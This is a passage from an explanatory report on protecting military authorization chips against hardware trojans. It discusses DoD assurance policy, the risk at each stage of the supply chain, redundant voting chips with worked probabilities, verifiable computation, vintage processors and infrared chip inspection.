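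The method grew out of a chip for military GPS receivers. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam or fake, so the US military has a more powerful, encrypted signal called M-code. The Military GPS User Equipment program wanted a small, low-power receiver card for M-code, and the card needed a new custom chip.

No accredited supplier had a suitable manufacturing process. The program and its contractors looked for a different design, a different technology or a requirement they could relax, but found nothing that would work. DoD's rules still required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused the program's requests for relief.

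The program then analyzed how it could use a commercial foundry with enough protection. It consulted Sandia, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of DoD organizations that check hardware and software for weaknesses. The head of acquisition approved the plan as a pilot. More than 80% of the plan overlapped with the requirements that DoD later drafted for the lowest of its three levels of assurance.

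The program also had to deal with arms export rules, which limit who may see military designs, so it kept the military features out of the chip until after manufacture. DoD helped get the rules clarified in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the chips, as they left the factory, were not subject to them.

An authorization component could use the same approach. If its owner loaded the public key and the weapon's identity after manufacture, the foundry might not know that the chip was for a weapon. But the verification circuit would still be in the layout, and a foundry worker who recognized it could look for the accept bit.

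Getting access to the process took more than two years. The program requested bids in December 2019, and in August 2023 the chip was still in design and verification. By then GlobalFoundries had gained accreditation for its 14 nm process, which is closely related to its 12 nm process. An accredited source may have become available before the GPS chip was ready to manufacture, although the program could hardly have planned on that in 2019.

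The more serious problem was access to the design. The program required its contractors to hand over all their design information and share it with JFAC. But the contractors had used blocks from other firms, whose licences and confidentiality agreements restricted what the contractors could share. The files they delivered lacked some critical blocks, which limited JFAC's ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently.

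A purchased design block is a good place to hide a function. Robert Graham suspected that the ProASIC3's hidden access function came from one. The buyer of an authorization component could refuse any block supplied without readable source code. This would be difficult for a GPS receiver but realistic for a signature verifier, which is much smaller.

### The RAMP pilot

DoD tried out quantifiable assurance in the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes program (RAMP), which Microsoft led. (RAMP-C, the program for advanced manufacturing at Intel, was separate.) Work on three chips began in November 2021. BAE Systems designed a processor for spacecraft and a chip that combines analog and digital circuits. Raytheon designed a digital transceiver as a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others. Intel made two of the chips and GlobalFoundries made the third, and the wafers were finished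 in May 2023.

Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data DoD requested. They were already collecting all of it except the country of origin, so most of the extra work was compiling and formatting it. This suggests that foundries could supply the data without changing their processes.

The pilot also exposed several problems:

- Companies reported the data by hand and in different formats.
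- Some licences allowed only named individuals to see a purchased block, and some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could view its output.
- Reviewers had a daunting amount of data and mostly checked each item separately. They might have learned more by comparing items, such as the files for purchased blocks and the chip's floor plan.
- The method treated all threats as equally likely and equally harmful.
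- Reviewers might find a problem only after work had moved on, when fixing it could be expensive.

The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. The panel doesn't describe the vulnerabilities, so it is hard to judge how much the method achieved.

The pilot is weak evidence that the method catches trojans. It covered only the lowest level of assurance and left out packaging, and reviewers were still evaluating the manufacturing data in August 2023. The panel also reports no trial in which someone planted a trojan to see whether the data would expose it, and quantifiable assurance has no known detection rate or false-alarm rate. Puschner and colleagues ran a blind contest of this kind for detection from photographs, which gave their method a known, if uncertain, detection rate.

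Staffing may be part of the explanation. DoD's pilot programs for the method had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time people, and government employees accounted for less than one full-time position.

### What the panel concluded

DoD had told its inspector general that it couldn't plan a move to quantifiable assurance until the method had proved at least as protective as Trusted Foundry. By 2022 a congressional committee was worried that this requirement was impossible to meet, because any security model is so hard to prove. The committee directed the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to carry out an independent review.

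Coleman chaired a panel of 27 experts from government, defense contractors, the chip industry and universities. The panel met four times, heard public and classified briefings, and reported a consensus in August 2023.

The panel called the name "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer, because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified". Reviewers can weigh evidence about a chip, but they can't calculate how trustworthy it is. The bound on false accepts, F + W, has the same problem, because nobody has a method for calculating W, the chance that a bad chip gives the wrong answer.

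The panel recommended an assurance case instead of a score. An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence and argument for it, and the assumptions behind them. For an authorization component, the claim might be that the chip enables the weapon only for orders signed with the commander's key. The evidence might include an independent reading of the whole design, photographs of five chips from the batch, and a test in which every chip rejected forged orders. One assumption would be that nobody replaced the chips after the photographs. Writing down that assumption would show the program office that it also needed a reliable record of who had held the chips.

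The panel also wanted programs to be able to add Trusted Foundry, quantifiable assurance, or both to ordinary commercial production, rejecting the idea that DoD had to choose between them. Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets. For integrity, it relies on the assumption that cleared staff have not sabotaged a chip, which the panel considered reasonable but impossible to prove. Quantifiable assurance adds checks on integrity but can't satisfy rules about who may see a secret design.

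A signature verifier needs integrity much more than secrecy, so the data checks would be the more useful half for it if its foundry had enough data to provide.

### How risky each stage is

The panel rated the risk that someone would alter a custom chip at each stage, given the protections available in 2023:

| Stage | Likelihood of a successful alteration | Overall risk to integrity |
|---|---|---|
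| Design | High | High |
| Verification | Medium | Medium-high |
| Mask fabrication | Low | Medium-low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low |
| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing the finished chip | High | High |
| Configuration and software | High | High |

The panel rated the consequences as high throughout, so its risk ratings differ only because of likelihood. It gave no fixed rating for setting requirements, building the chip into a weapon, or operating and maintaining it, because the risk depends on each program's decisions.

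The panel noted that DoD has the most influence over the riskiest stages. A defense contractor usually designs the chip and can follow DoD's instructions, while a large foundry has little reason to change its process for a small customer. The panel therefore advised against prioritizing masks and wafers for new security spending.

These ratings are expert judgments, and the panel published no calculations to support them. Several members worked for companies with an interest in DoD buying more commercial chips and services, including Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft. They also knew how modern factories work, which most outside researchers can't observe, and they served with experts from the NSA and Sandia. The classified briefings may have included good evidence for the ratings, but the public can't check it.

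### Whether fabrication is the safest stage

According to the panel, an adversary would find it "extremely difficult" to alter a chip during fabrication without anyone detecting it. That seems to conflict with A2 and the other trojans that researchers have designed for an attacker at the foundry. Much of the conflict disappears if the attack is split into steps:

P(attack succeeds) = P(access) × P(trojan works, given access) × P(nobody notices, given that it works).

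The trojan research is mostly about whether a trojan works, and A2 shows that the probability of it working can be high. The research also gives some evidence that the customer might not notice the trojan.

But the researchers assumed an attacker would have access instead of testing whether one could get it. Yang and colleagues sent their foundry a layout that already contained the trojan, so they didn't have to get past the foundry's guards, file controls or inspections. Dorschel and colleagues never had their altered chips made. None of this work shows how hard it would be for a real employee to change another company's chip, which is the difficulty the panel had in mind.

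Even so, the panel's wording looks too strong for a change to the layout file. A foundry's measurements show whether the wafers match its expectations, and altering the file changes those expectations. The attack's success would then depend on how well the foundry protected its files. Foundries keep their file-protection procedures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel's phrase "extremely difficult" is accurate.

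The ratings also cover fewer chips than the debate about them suggests. The panel concentrated on digital custom chips from the newest processes, roughly 12 nm and below, where machines do most of the handling. A2 was a 65 nm chip, and an authorization component might use 180 nm. People may have more opportunities to interfere at an older plant, so a modern plant's low rating doesn't apply there.

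There are still good reasons to think that design is riskier than fabrication. A designer knows the whole circuit, while a foundry worker has to find the accept bit in an unlabelled layout. Rekhi and colleagues' scores for combinations of insiders also suggest that design is riskier, and the best-documented hidden functions, in the ProASIC3 and the Fudan card, were part of the design.

The record of hidden functions is biased because outsiders would find it harder to discover a foundry trojan with a secret trigger. The panel's chart for custom chips also has no separate stage for distribution, where counterfeiters sold the military most of its known bad parts.

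The ranking is probably right about where DoD should spend its next dollar, but it is a poor reason to skip checks on the finished silicon of an authorization component. An attacker who finds the design well guarded may try the foundry instead, and photographing five chips is a small expense compared with the harm of losing control of a weapon.

### Levels of assurance

JFAC uses three levels of assurance to decide how much protection a chip needs. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines them for FPGAs and custom chips by the harm that a failure could cause and the attackers that the program must guard against:

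| Level | Harm if the system fails or an enemy subverts it | Attacker's access | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DoD loses some capability but keeps the essential ones | One easy point of entry, such as one American without a clearance | Up to about 6 person-years |
| 2 | Grave, but backups can take over | One difficult point, such as one American with a clearance, or several easy ones | Up to 50 person-years |
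| 3 | Extremely grave, possibly a threat to the government's existence | Several difficult points | A national priority |

Programs at the higher levels must also guard against all the threats from the lower ones.

The NSA counts published academic research as existing technology, available even to a level 1 attacker. By these criteria, one uncleared foundry worker who could add a triggered trojan with six person-years of effort would be a level 1 threat, the most likely kind. The panel's low rating for fabrication makes sense only if one worker at a modern plant couldn't do this alone.

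A program first assigns a level to the whole weapon and then to each component. A component gets the weapon's level if its failure would cause the mission to fail or degrade unacceptably. An authorization component qualifies because a false refusal disables the weapon and a false accept could let an enemy use it.

A component also can't have a lower level than any component it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection with. The memory holding the public key would therefore need the same level as the verifier. The power supply might too, since the NSA gives power distribution as an example of a simple function whose subversion could be catastrophic.

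This rule could cause trouble for the processor that recognizes targets, which is likely to be an advanced commercial chip. If its connection to the authorization component were unfiltered, the processor would have to meet the same assurance level as that component. Designers could avoid this by filtering the connection so that the processor could send only short requests in a fixed format.

It is less clear which level the whole weapon would need. One type of cheap drone might be level 1, because DoD would still have its other weapons if those drones failed. A standard authorization chip used in many types of conventional weapon could fall between levels 2 and 3. One altered mask could affect all of those weapons, and level 2 excludes failures that cascade across many DoD systems, but level 3 is for threats to the country's existence.

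Level 3 would be the safer choice for a shared chip, and nuclear weapons would presumably need it in any case. The DoD official who approves the weapon program's progress makes the final decision about the weapon's level.

### What the highest level requires

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), which sets out the level 3 requirements for FPGAs, tells programs to assume that at least one person with a security clearance is working for the enemy. Clearances and classified buildings are therefore not enough alone, and many of the protections use two teams or an independent team.

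The guide covers ten threats, including malicious counterfeits, tampered design software and a swapped configuration file. Several of its measures would help an authorization component:

- Use cleared staff to design the logic, and have other people review it.
- Accept purchased blocks only in readable form, and examine them for malicious functions.
- Rebuild the configuration file from its source to confirm that the two match.
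- Make the FPGA authenticate the configuration file every time it loads.
- Disable the pins that give access to the test port.
- Check the cryptographic identifier in each FPGA to make sure that it is genuine.

Authenticating the logic each time it is loaded would prevent someone in a repair depot from simply installing logic that always outputs "enable". The identifier could reveal a counterfeit FPGA, but a genuine one with a hidden function would still pass.

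None of the ten threats is specifically a change made during fabrication, which fits the panel's view that the foundry is a lesser worry. The guide does include an adversary who modifies the FPGA's own design, as an insider at its maker could. The only measure it lists for this is to consult JFAC. That is understandable, because a buyer can't inspect or change that design, but it leaves a weapon program with no defense it can apply by itself.

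The requirements cover buying an FPGA, programming it, and first attaching it to a circuit board. After that, the acquisition program must work out its own protection as the boards go into larger systems. For cheap drones that pass through many hands, much of the danger arises in these later stages, which the requirements don't cover.

### From "quantifiable" to "evidence-based"

The panel proposed a new name, Microelectronics Assurance for National and Economic Security, to cover both approaches. The Department of Defense chose a shorter one, "evidence-based assurance", in its June 2025 instruction on chips, and defines it as justified confidence from a logical, risk-informed evaluation of evidence backed by data. This follows the panel's advice to weigh evidence without claiming to measure assurance.

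The new term is also broader. The instruction tells DoD organizations to consider purchased design blocks, security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits, and whether an accredited supplier made the chip, so accreditation has become one piece of evidence among several. The list omits the factory records that were central to quantifiable assurance, though it allows for other factors.

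DoD was still explaining the policy in 2026. That March, GOMACTech, a conference on chips for government use, held a half-day workshop where participants could comment on the instruction and practise applying it to particular cases. Under the instruction, DMEA, the agency that accredits suppliers, is responsible for setting criteria for using evidence-based assurance.

Guidance for custom chips has taken longer than guidance for FPGAs. The NSA had published FPGA guides for all three levels by June 2023, but it did not release its first two reports on custom chips until August 25, 2026. One is a catalog of threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The other is a guide to level 1, which *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes as the first of three planned guides.

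Rambus, a company that sells chip designs, reports that the level 1 guide keeps the existing rule on accredited suppliers and calls for extra checks unless those suppliers do all the design and manufacturing. The guide covers threats from the initial requirements through wafer manufacturing to packaging and delivery. It does not cover software that runs on the chip, so a weapons program would have to check an authorization component's software separately.

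NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists no guide for custom chips at level 2 or 3, and none for COTS parts, although the agency planned a set of COTS guides in 2022. A program building a custom authorization chip at level 3 would have to work out its protections directly with JFAC's laboratories. In 2023 Coleman's panel found that JFAC lacked the resources to support programs in this way, and that many people in DoD didn't know what its laboratories could do.

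## Building a reliable check from chips that may be bad

None of the tests or factories described so far can guarantee that a particular chip is clean. Designers can instead assume that some chips will be bad, use several from different makers, and arrange them so that no single chip can cause a false accept. Aircraft designers already do this for ordinary faults. The Boeing 777's main flight computer runs its calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote.

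*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deliberate sabotage. Its device, Myst, splits a private key among smartcard chips from different manufacturers.

### How Myst splits a key

A device that signs documents normally keeps its private key in one chip, where a trojan could leak it. Copying the 777's design would increase this risk, because all three chips would hold the key and any one of them could leak it. Mavroudis makes this point about fault-tolerant computers in general in slides also titled *A Touch of Evil*. Myst therefore gives each chip only a share of the key.

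The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a fixed public point G by a secret number x is easy, but nobody can feasibly work out x from the result. Three chips create a key like this:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number xᵢ and calculates Yᵢ = xᵢ·G.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ, which commits it to that value without revealing it.
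3. Once every chip has all the hashes, the chips reveal their Yᵢ and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the three values to get the public key, Y. The private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no chip ever calculates this sum.

Without step 2, a bad chip could wait for the other two values and then choose its own so that the total was a public key whose private key it knew.

To sign a message, each chip uses a second secret number, rᵢ, and publishes Rᵢ = rᵢ·G. The computer that wants the signature adds these to get R. Each chip then hashes R together with the message's digest and a serial number to get a number e, and returns

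σᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ·e.

The computer adds the three answers to get σ. Anyone with the public key can check the result, because

σ·G + e·Y = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)·G = R,

and hashing this R with the same digest and serial number must give e again. A chip must never use the same rᵢ for two messages, since anyone with both answers could then solve for xᵢ. Each chip therefore refuses a serial number it has used before.

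The key stays secret as long as at least one chip is good, even if one attacker controls all the others. It also stays secret if every chip is bad, provided that different attackers control them and don't cooperate. If each of k chips has an independent probability p of being bad, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − pᵏ. The cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, while the chance of failure falls exponentially.

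The security proof for signing covers only an attacker who obtains a fixed number of signatures, and the guarantee weakens quickly as that number grows.

### The prototype

Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, each combining chips from different manufacturers. An FPGA passes messages between the chips, but the design doesn't need to trust it because the chips sign what they send. Suitable cards cost $1 to $20 each.

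Signing took 517 milliseconds and decryption 119. The signing time excludes preparing R, which the board can do in advance. Using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 1% to these times, because the chips work simultaneously. Generating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one, because the chips must exchange messages. With all 40 groups working, the board could produce 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second.

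The prototype does not protect against a chip sabotaged to stop working. All three chips in a group must take part, so any one can block the group. Every group uses chips from the same three makers, so a saboteur at one maker could shut down the whole board. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that secretly leaks a key. They note that requiring only some of the chips in each group would keep the device running but tolerate fewer malicious chips.

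### What carries over to a verifier

Myst would be directly useful at the command post, which holds a private key and could wait half a second for a signature. However, Myst relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

The weapon's authorization component holds no private key, so it can use a simpler design. Designers can copy the same public key to several chips, which would not work with a private key. Each chip verifies the whole order, and the weapon can act only if enough of them agree.

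Each Myst chip contains a check of this kind. Before acting on a computer's request, the chip verifies that the computer signed it and is on a list of authorized users.

### Two out of three, or all three

Suppose each of three chips has an independent 5% chance of being subverted by an attacker, and a subverted chip accepts the attacker's orders. Suppose also that each chip wrongly refuses a valid order 1% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the chance of subversion.

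If all three chips must agree, a false accept requires three subverted chips:

0.05³ = 0.0125%.

If two are enough, it requires at least two:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%.

The same formulas give the probability of a blocked order. When all three must agree, one refusal blocks it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³. When only two must agree, blocking it takes two refusals.

| Rule | False accept | False refusal by accident | Attacker can disable the weapon |
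|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.03% | 0.725% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 14.3% |

The last column is for an attacker who uses the subverted chips as kill switches instead. Requiring all three chips to agree makes this attack easier, because subverting any one of them is enough.

Requiring two of three chips to accept an order is better than relying on a single chip in every column. Requiring all three gives by far the fewest false accepts but the most refusals. For a weapon that could be turned against its owners, the stricter rule seems better, partly for the reason Mavroudis and colleagues give. Crews can find a worn chip by sending a valid test order before a mission, but a subverted chip will pass that test. A chip with a kill switch would pass it too, so an army that expected one might prefer two out of three.

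Across a fleet of 100,000 drones, accidental refusals would be scattered, with the stricter rule grounding about 2,970 drones and the looser one about 30. Subversion would probably affect many drones at once, because one altered mask affects every chip it prints. The 0.0125% is therefore closer to the chance that an attacker could command all 100,000 drones than to a forecast that 12 or 13 of them are bad.

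### When one cause affects every chip

These results depend on the chips being independent. Now add a 1% chance of something that subverts all three together. With all three required to agree, the probability of a false accept becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.01%.

Almost all of that comes from the common cause. Three chips were 400 times safer than one, but now they are only about five times safer. Adding chips barely helps:

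| Chips that must all agree | False accept, independent | False accept, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |
| 10 | practically zero | 1.00% |

Cutting the common cause from 1% to 0.1% would lower the three-chip figure to about 0.11%, a far larger reduction than any number of extra chips could achieve. With two out of three, the figure is 1.72% when the common cause is 1%.

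Chips that look independent may still contain the same purchased design block, come from the same foundry, or pass through the same broker. They may also run the same code, as Myst's cards do, and Mavroudis calls that code a single point of failure. Mavroudis and colleagues list NXP and Infineon among independent manufacturers, but both companies once sold another type of card that opened with the same hidden key. In a weapon, the chips would probably also share a power supply and get their public key from the same office.

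An attacker is also a common cause of failure. Someone who wants to command a weapon and learns that it needs three votes will try to subvert all three chips, and subverting one may make it easier to subvert the others. But unrelated attackers who each control one chip can't produce a false accept unless they work together, so a calculation that assumes independence overstates the danger from them.

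Designers can reduce these links by choosing different makers, foundries and signature software, and by having separate teams write the code. They can also use chips with different protections. *Cryptographic Hardware from Untrusted Components*, the project website of University College London, Enigmabridge and Masaryk University, recommends this because the attacker must then defeat every protection.

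*ResiLogic* (2024) creates diversity within a single chip by building redundant copies of a circuit from different combinations of gates. One flaw is then less likely to affect every copy. But the copies would still share a mask and a foundry, so separate chips are the safer choice for something as small as a verifier.

### What still has to be trusted

A circuit has to combine the votes, and a bad one could ignore them all. Myst's chips can check who signed a message, but a firing circuit responds to a voltage or current no matter who caused it.

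Some trusted hardware therefore seems unavoidable, and theoretical work supports this. In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) build on a 2016 proof that a general method can make any circuit resilient to trojans. They write that the method requires a number of trusted gates.

The combining circuit can be tiny. If it requires all three votes, it needs one AND gate, about eight transistors in ordinary chip technology. A two-out-of-three vote takes about 18 transistors. Either circuit has only three inputs, so a tester can try all eight input combinations in a fraction of a second.

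A trojan in this circuit would also be hard to trigger. The circuit receives only the votes, not the order, and honest verifiers vote "block" on anything an outsider can send. An attacker who controlled one verifier could send a signal through its vote wire, perhaps by switching it rapidly as A2's trigger requires. A simple filter that removes rapid changes would make that harder.

The designers could replace the combining circuit with three switches in series on the firing line, each controlled by one verifier. Current then flows only if all three are closed. A switch that sticks closed would remove its verifier's vote without any visible effect, so crews would have to test each switch separately.

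The last stretch of wire to the actuator still needs protection, because anyone who can apply a voltage there bypasses every chip. It should be short and sealed inside the same housing as the actuator. Designers also have to stop a bad verifier from interfering with the others through a shared power supply or clock.

There are several ways to get a combining circuit that deserves this much trust:

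| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transistors or relays on a board | Inspectors can see and test the whole circuit | The parts are bulky and may be counterfeit, like the transistors in the Navy's targeting systems |
| A simple chip on an old process | There are few cells to check, and they are large enough to photograph easily | Old plants offer less production data |
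| An accredited plant, or a government fab like Sandia's | Cleared staff make the chip and keep records of who handled it | One hostile insider could still alter it |
| Inspectable silicon | The owner can look at the circuit after installation | Small changes may be invisible |

An accredited plant with an old process could make the combining circuit in an inspectable package. The circuit would be small enough that both accredited manufacture and an inspectable package should be affordable.

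A trusted circuit can look for wrong answers as well as count votes. *Trojan-resilience without cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that puts several untrusted copies of a circuit inside a simpler trusted one. If a tester first tries the copies on T inputs, the trusted circuit will catch any trojan that misbehaves on significantly more than 1/T of inputs. The paper proves this for a design with 12 copies and conjectures that two would be enough.

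That guarantee is too weak for a weapon, because one false accept could be all the attacker needs. A verifier that ran 10,000 tests a second for a day would reach T = 864 million. A trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit value would misbehave on about one input in 18 billion billion, which is far below the limit.

### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

A buyer may need more computing power than chips from any trusted foundry can provide. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes pairing an advanced chip from an untrusted foundry with a slow chip from a trusted one. In the paper's system, Zebra, the fast chip does the calculation and proves to the slow chip that the answer is right.

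The proof works like a cross-examination. Zebra treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip asks random questions about each layer, starting from the answer and working back to the input, which it can check itself. The fast chip can't predict the questions, so it is very unlikely to keep a false story consistent through all the layers. The chance that a wrong answer survives is less than

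(log₂|y| + 5d·log₂G) / |F|,

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer, and |F| the size of the number system. With 20 layers, 2¹⁴ operations and outputs per layer, and numbers up to about 2⁶¹, that is 1,414/2⁶¹, or about 6 in 10 million billion.

This guarantee holds whatever the trojan does and whatever triggers it. No test of a finished chip gives a guarantee nearly as broad. The slow chip doesn't have to find the trojan, because it rejects every wrong answer. However, the fast chip can still fail to answer, so the method prevents false accepts but not false refusals.

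The main objection is that the fast chip must do orders of magnitude more work than computing the answer alone would take. Zebra is more efficient than running the whole calculation on the trusted chip only if the fast chip's technology is more than a decade ahead and the calculation has tens of thousands of operations. It also suits arithmetic much better than comparisons. In one example, multiplying elliptic-curve points, a basic step in many signature checks, Zebra was about twice as efficient as the trusted chip on its own. But that required several hundred multiplications at once, and a weapon usually has one order to check.

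Zebra's operator also needs regular deliveries of a hard drive containing precomputed data. Wahby, Ji and colleagues call this assumption "preposterous" in their next paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017). Their new system, Giraffe, does not need the drive. With the precomputation counted, it breaks even at about 30 parallel copies of a calculation, and it handles calculations 500 times larger than Zebra could. Both results come from modelling and simulation, and the researchers did not have either system made as a chip.

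An authorization component doesn't need such a scheme, because the slow trusted chip can verify the signature itself with much less work. Wahby and colleagues make a similar point about their own system for cases where the buyer already has a good enough trusted processor.

They are also sceptical of the simpler approach of comparing chips from two foundries, which gives no protection if the foundries collude. They consider collusion a real possibility because only 13 foundries in five countries were at the leading edge. That is a good objection for advanced processors, but a signature verifier can use a much older process, so its designers have more foundries to choose from.

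### A processor older than the problem

Another way to get a trustworthy chip is to use one made before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, did this for arms control inspections.

An inspector watching a country dismantle a nuclear warhead wants to know that the warhead is real. Its radiation would show this but also reveal design secrets. Engineers have therefore tried since the late 1980s to build a device that measures the radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. No design has satisfied both. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser describes how a country that controls the weapon, the device and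 the inspection site could guarantee a false accept: "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Kütt and Glaser built their device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, runs at 1 MHz and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. They argue that a hidden function would be extremely difficult to fit into something with so little computing power. They also consider it implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had thought of, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed ever since. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

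The device compares the radiation from a warhead with a stored template from a genuine one. It sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number measured in each range and Tᵢ is the number in the template. A large result means that the object doesn't match. The team used a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the results never overlapped. A typical inspection would take two to three minutes. The team hasn't tested the device on a real warhead.

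However, the host might supply a new chip made to look old. Counterfeiters routinely change date codes, and a company still makes 6502s. Kütt and Glaser recognize this problem and planned either to compare chips with the known circuit by high-resolution X-ray microscopy or to find a way to confirm the chips' age or origin. The X-ray comparison would be more convincing, and it would make the chips' age less important.

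Another weakness is that the rest of the device isn't as old or simple as the 6502. The team designed two new circuit boards to power the detector and feed its signals to the computer, and a hidden function in those boards could falsify the data before it reached the 6502. The designs are public, and the team suggests replacing the ready-made power module with separate parts, but someone would still have to check every chip on the boards.

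A 6502 could probably verify an order, though slowly. RSA, one of NIST's approved signature methods, takes 17 multiplications of 256-byte numbers with a common choice of key. Allow 65,536 single-byte multiplications for each one, the same again to reduce the result, and 100 clock cycles for every step:

17 × 131,072 × 100 ≈ 223 million cycles,

or nearly four minutes at 1 MHz. That might do for an order given before launch but not for one sent to a drone above its target.

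The principle is more useful to a weapon's designers than the processor itself. They could build the combining circuit from common parts made before the weapon program began, when nobody could have known where the parts would go. This protects against a targeted trojan but not against a function that the maker put in every chip, such as the one in the ProASIC3. The parts must also come from storage with good records, because old chips bought on the open market may be counterfeit.

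### Chips that the owner can inspect

Makers of security chips rarely help buyers check them. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, used an FPGA in his password device even though a security chip would have been much cheaper. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on his blog Bunnie Studios, explains that users have no way to tell whether a security chip is real or fake.

Two projects began selling chips with more open designs in 2026. The first is OpenTitan, a chip that verifies a computer's software before it runs, a job much like verifying an order. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebook laptops were on sale with the chip, which Nuvoton makes. Anyone can read the design and have it manufactured. The chip can already check one type of quantum-resistant signature, and Google is working on a second version that will support ML-DSA.

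A readable design addresses the problem of functions that a designer hides in a chip. Google says that its tests exercise more than 90% of the design and that over 40,000 of them run every night. That is thorough, but a hidden function could lie in the rest, so reviewers still have to read the code. Outsiders have also examined the silicon. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, analysed both early and production chips under a strong attack model. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that the work identified key vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip. Most makers of security chips would not let the public read such findings.

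An open design doesn't prove that the foundry followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which discusses chips that rival countries might use to monitor each other, calls for checking the finished chip as well as the design.

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to check finished chips with infrared imaging. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, lit chips from behind at 1,070 nanometres, and photographed the circuit. The method leaves the chip intact and works after it is mounted on a circuit board, as long as the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. An owner could therefore inspect the chip in a weapon, not just a sample from the same batch.

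The smallest detail Huang could see was about 1.1 micrometres across, while a logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The camera can show whether a memory block has the right size and position, but not whether someone has swapped one gate for another. It can't show changes in doping either. A2's trigger would cover about ten pixels at best.

Huang proposes adding a self-test to check details too small for the camera to see. A trojan might be designed to produce the right answers, but a well-designed test would make this require enough extra circuitry to show up on camera. He roughly calculates that on a 28-nanometre chip, a test that tracks a few extra bits could be enough, but he hasn't demonstrated this with a trojan.

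An older process would make the pictures more useful. If gate height is proportional to node size, a gate at 180 nanometres would be about 5 micrometres tall, several times the smallest visible detail. An inspector might then see individual gates, but probably couldn't tell similar ones apart.

Infrared inspection could also catch a chip that someone had swapped in the field. A depot could compare each chip with a reference picture and reject any with the wrong layout. The picture would not show which public key the chip holds, so the depot would have to test that separately. A sealed enclosure that protects the chip from tampering would also block the camera, so the depot would have to open it for the inspection and then reseal it.

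The second new product, the Baochip-1x, is a small processor in a package designed for this kind of inspection. Its maker, Baochip, sold an evaluation board for $9.50 in a crowdfunding campaign that ended in March 2026. Most of the design for the chip's computing circuits is public, and so is its startup software. The chip can check signatures on that software.

The chip also shows that complete openness is expensive. Baochip could not afford its own masks, so it shares a set with another company, Crossbar. Each finished chip contains both companies' circuits, and the factory permanently turns off Crossbar's features on the chips Baochip sells. Baochip discloses this and says it is common practice in the industry. But an infrared picture can show only that the extra circuits are there, not that they are off. A chip made only to verify orders could leave out everything it doesn't use, and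 an inspector could then reject any chip with a block that the design doesn't explain.
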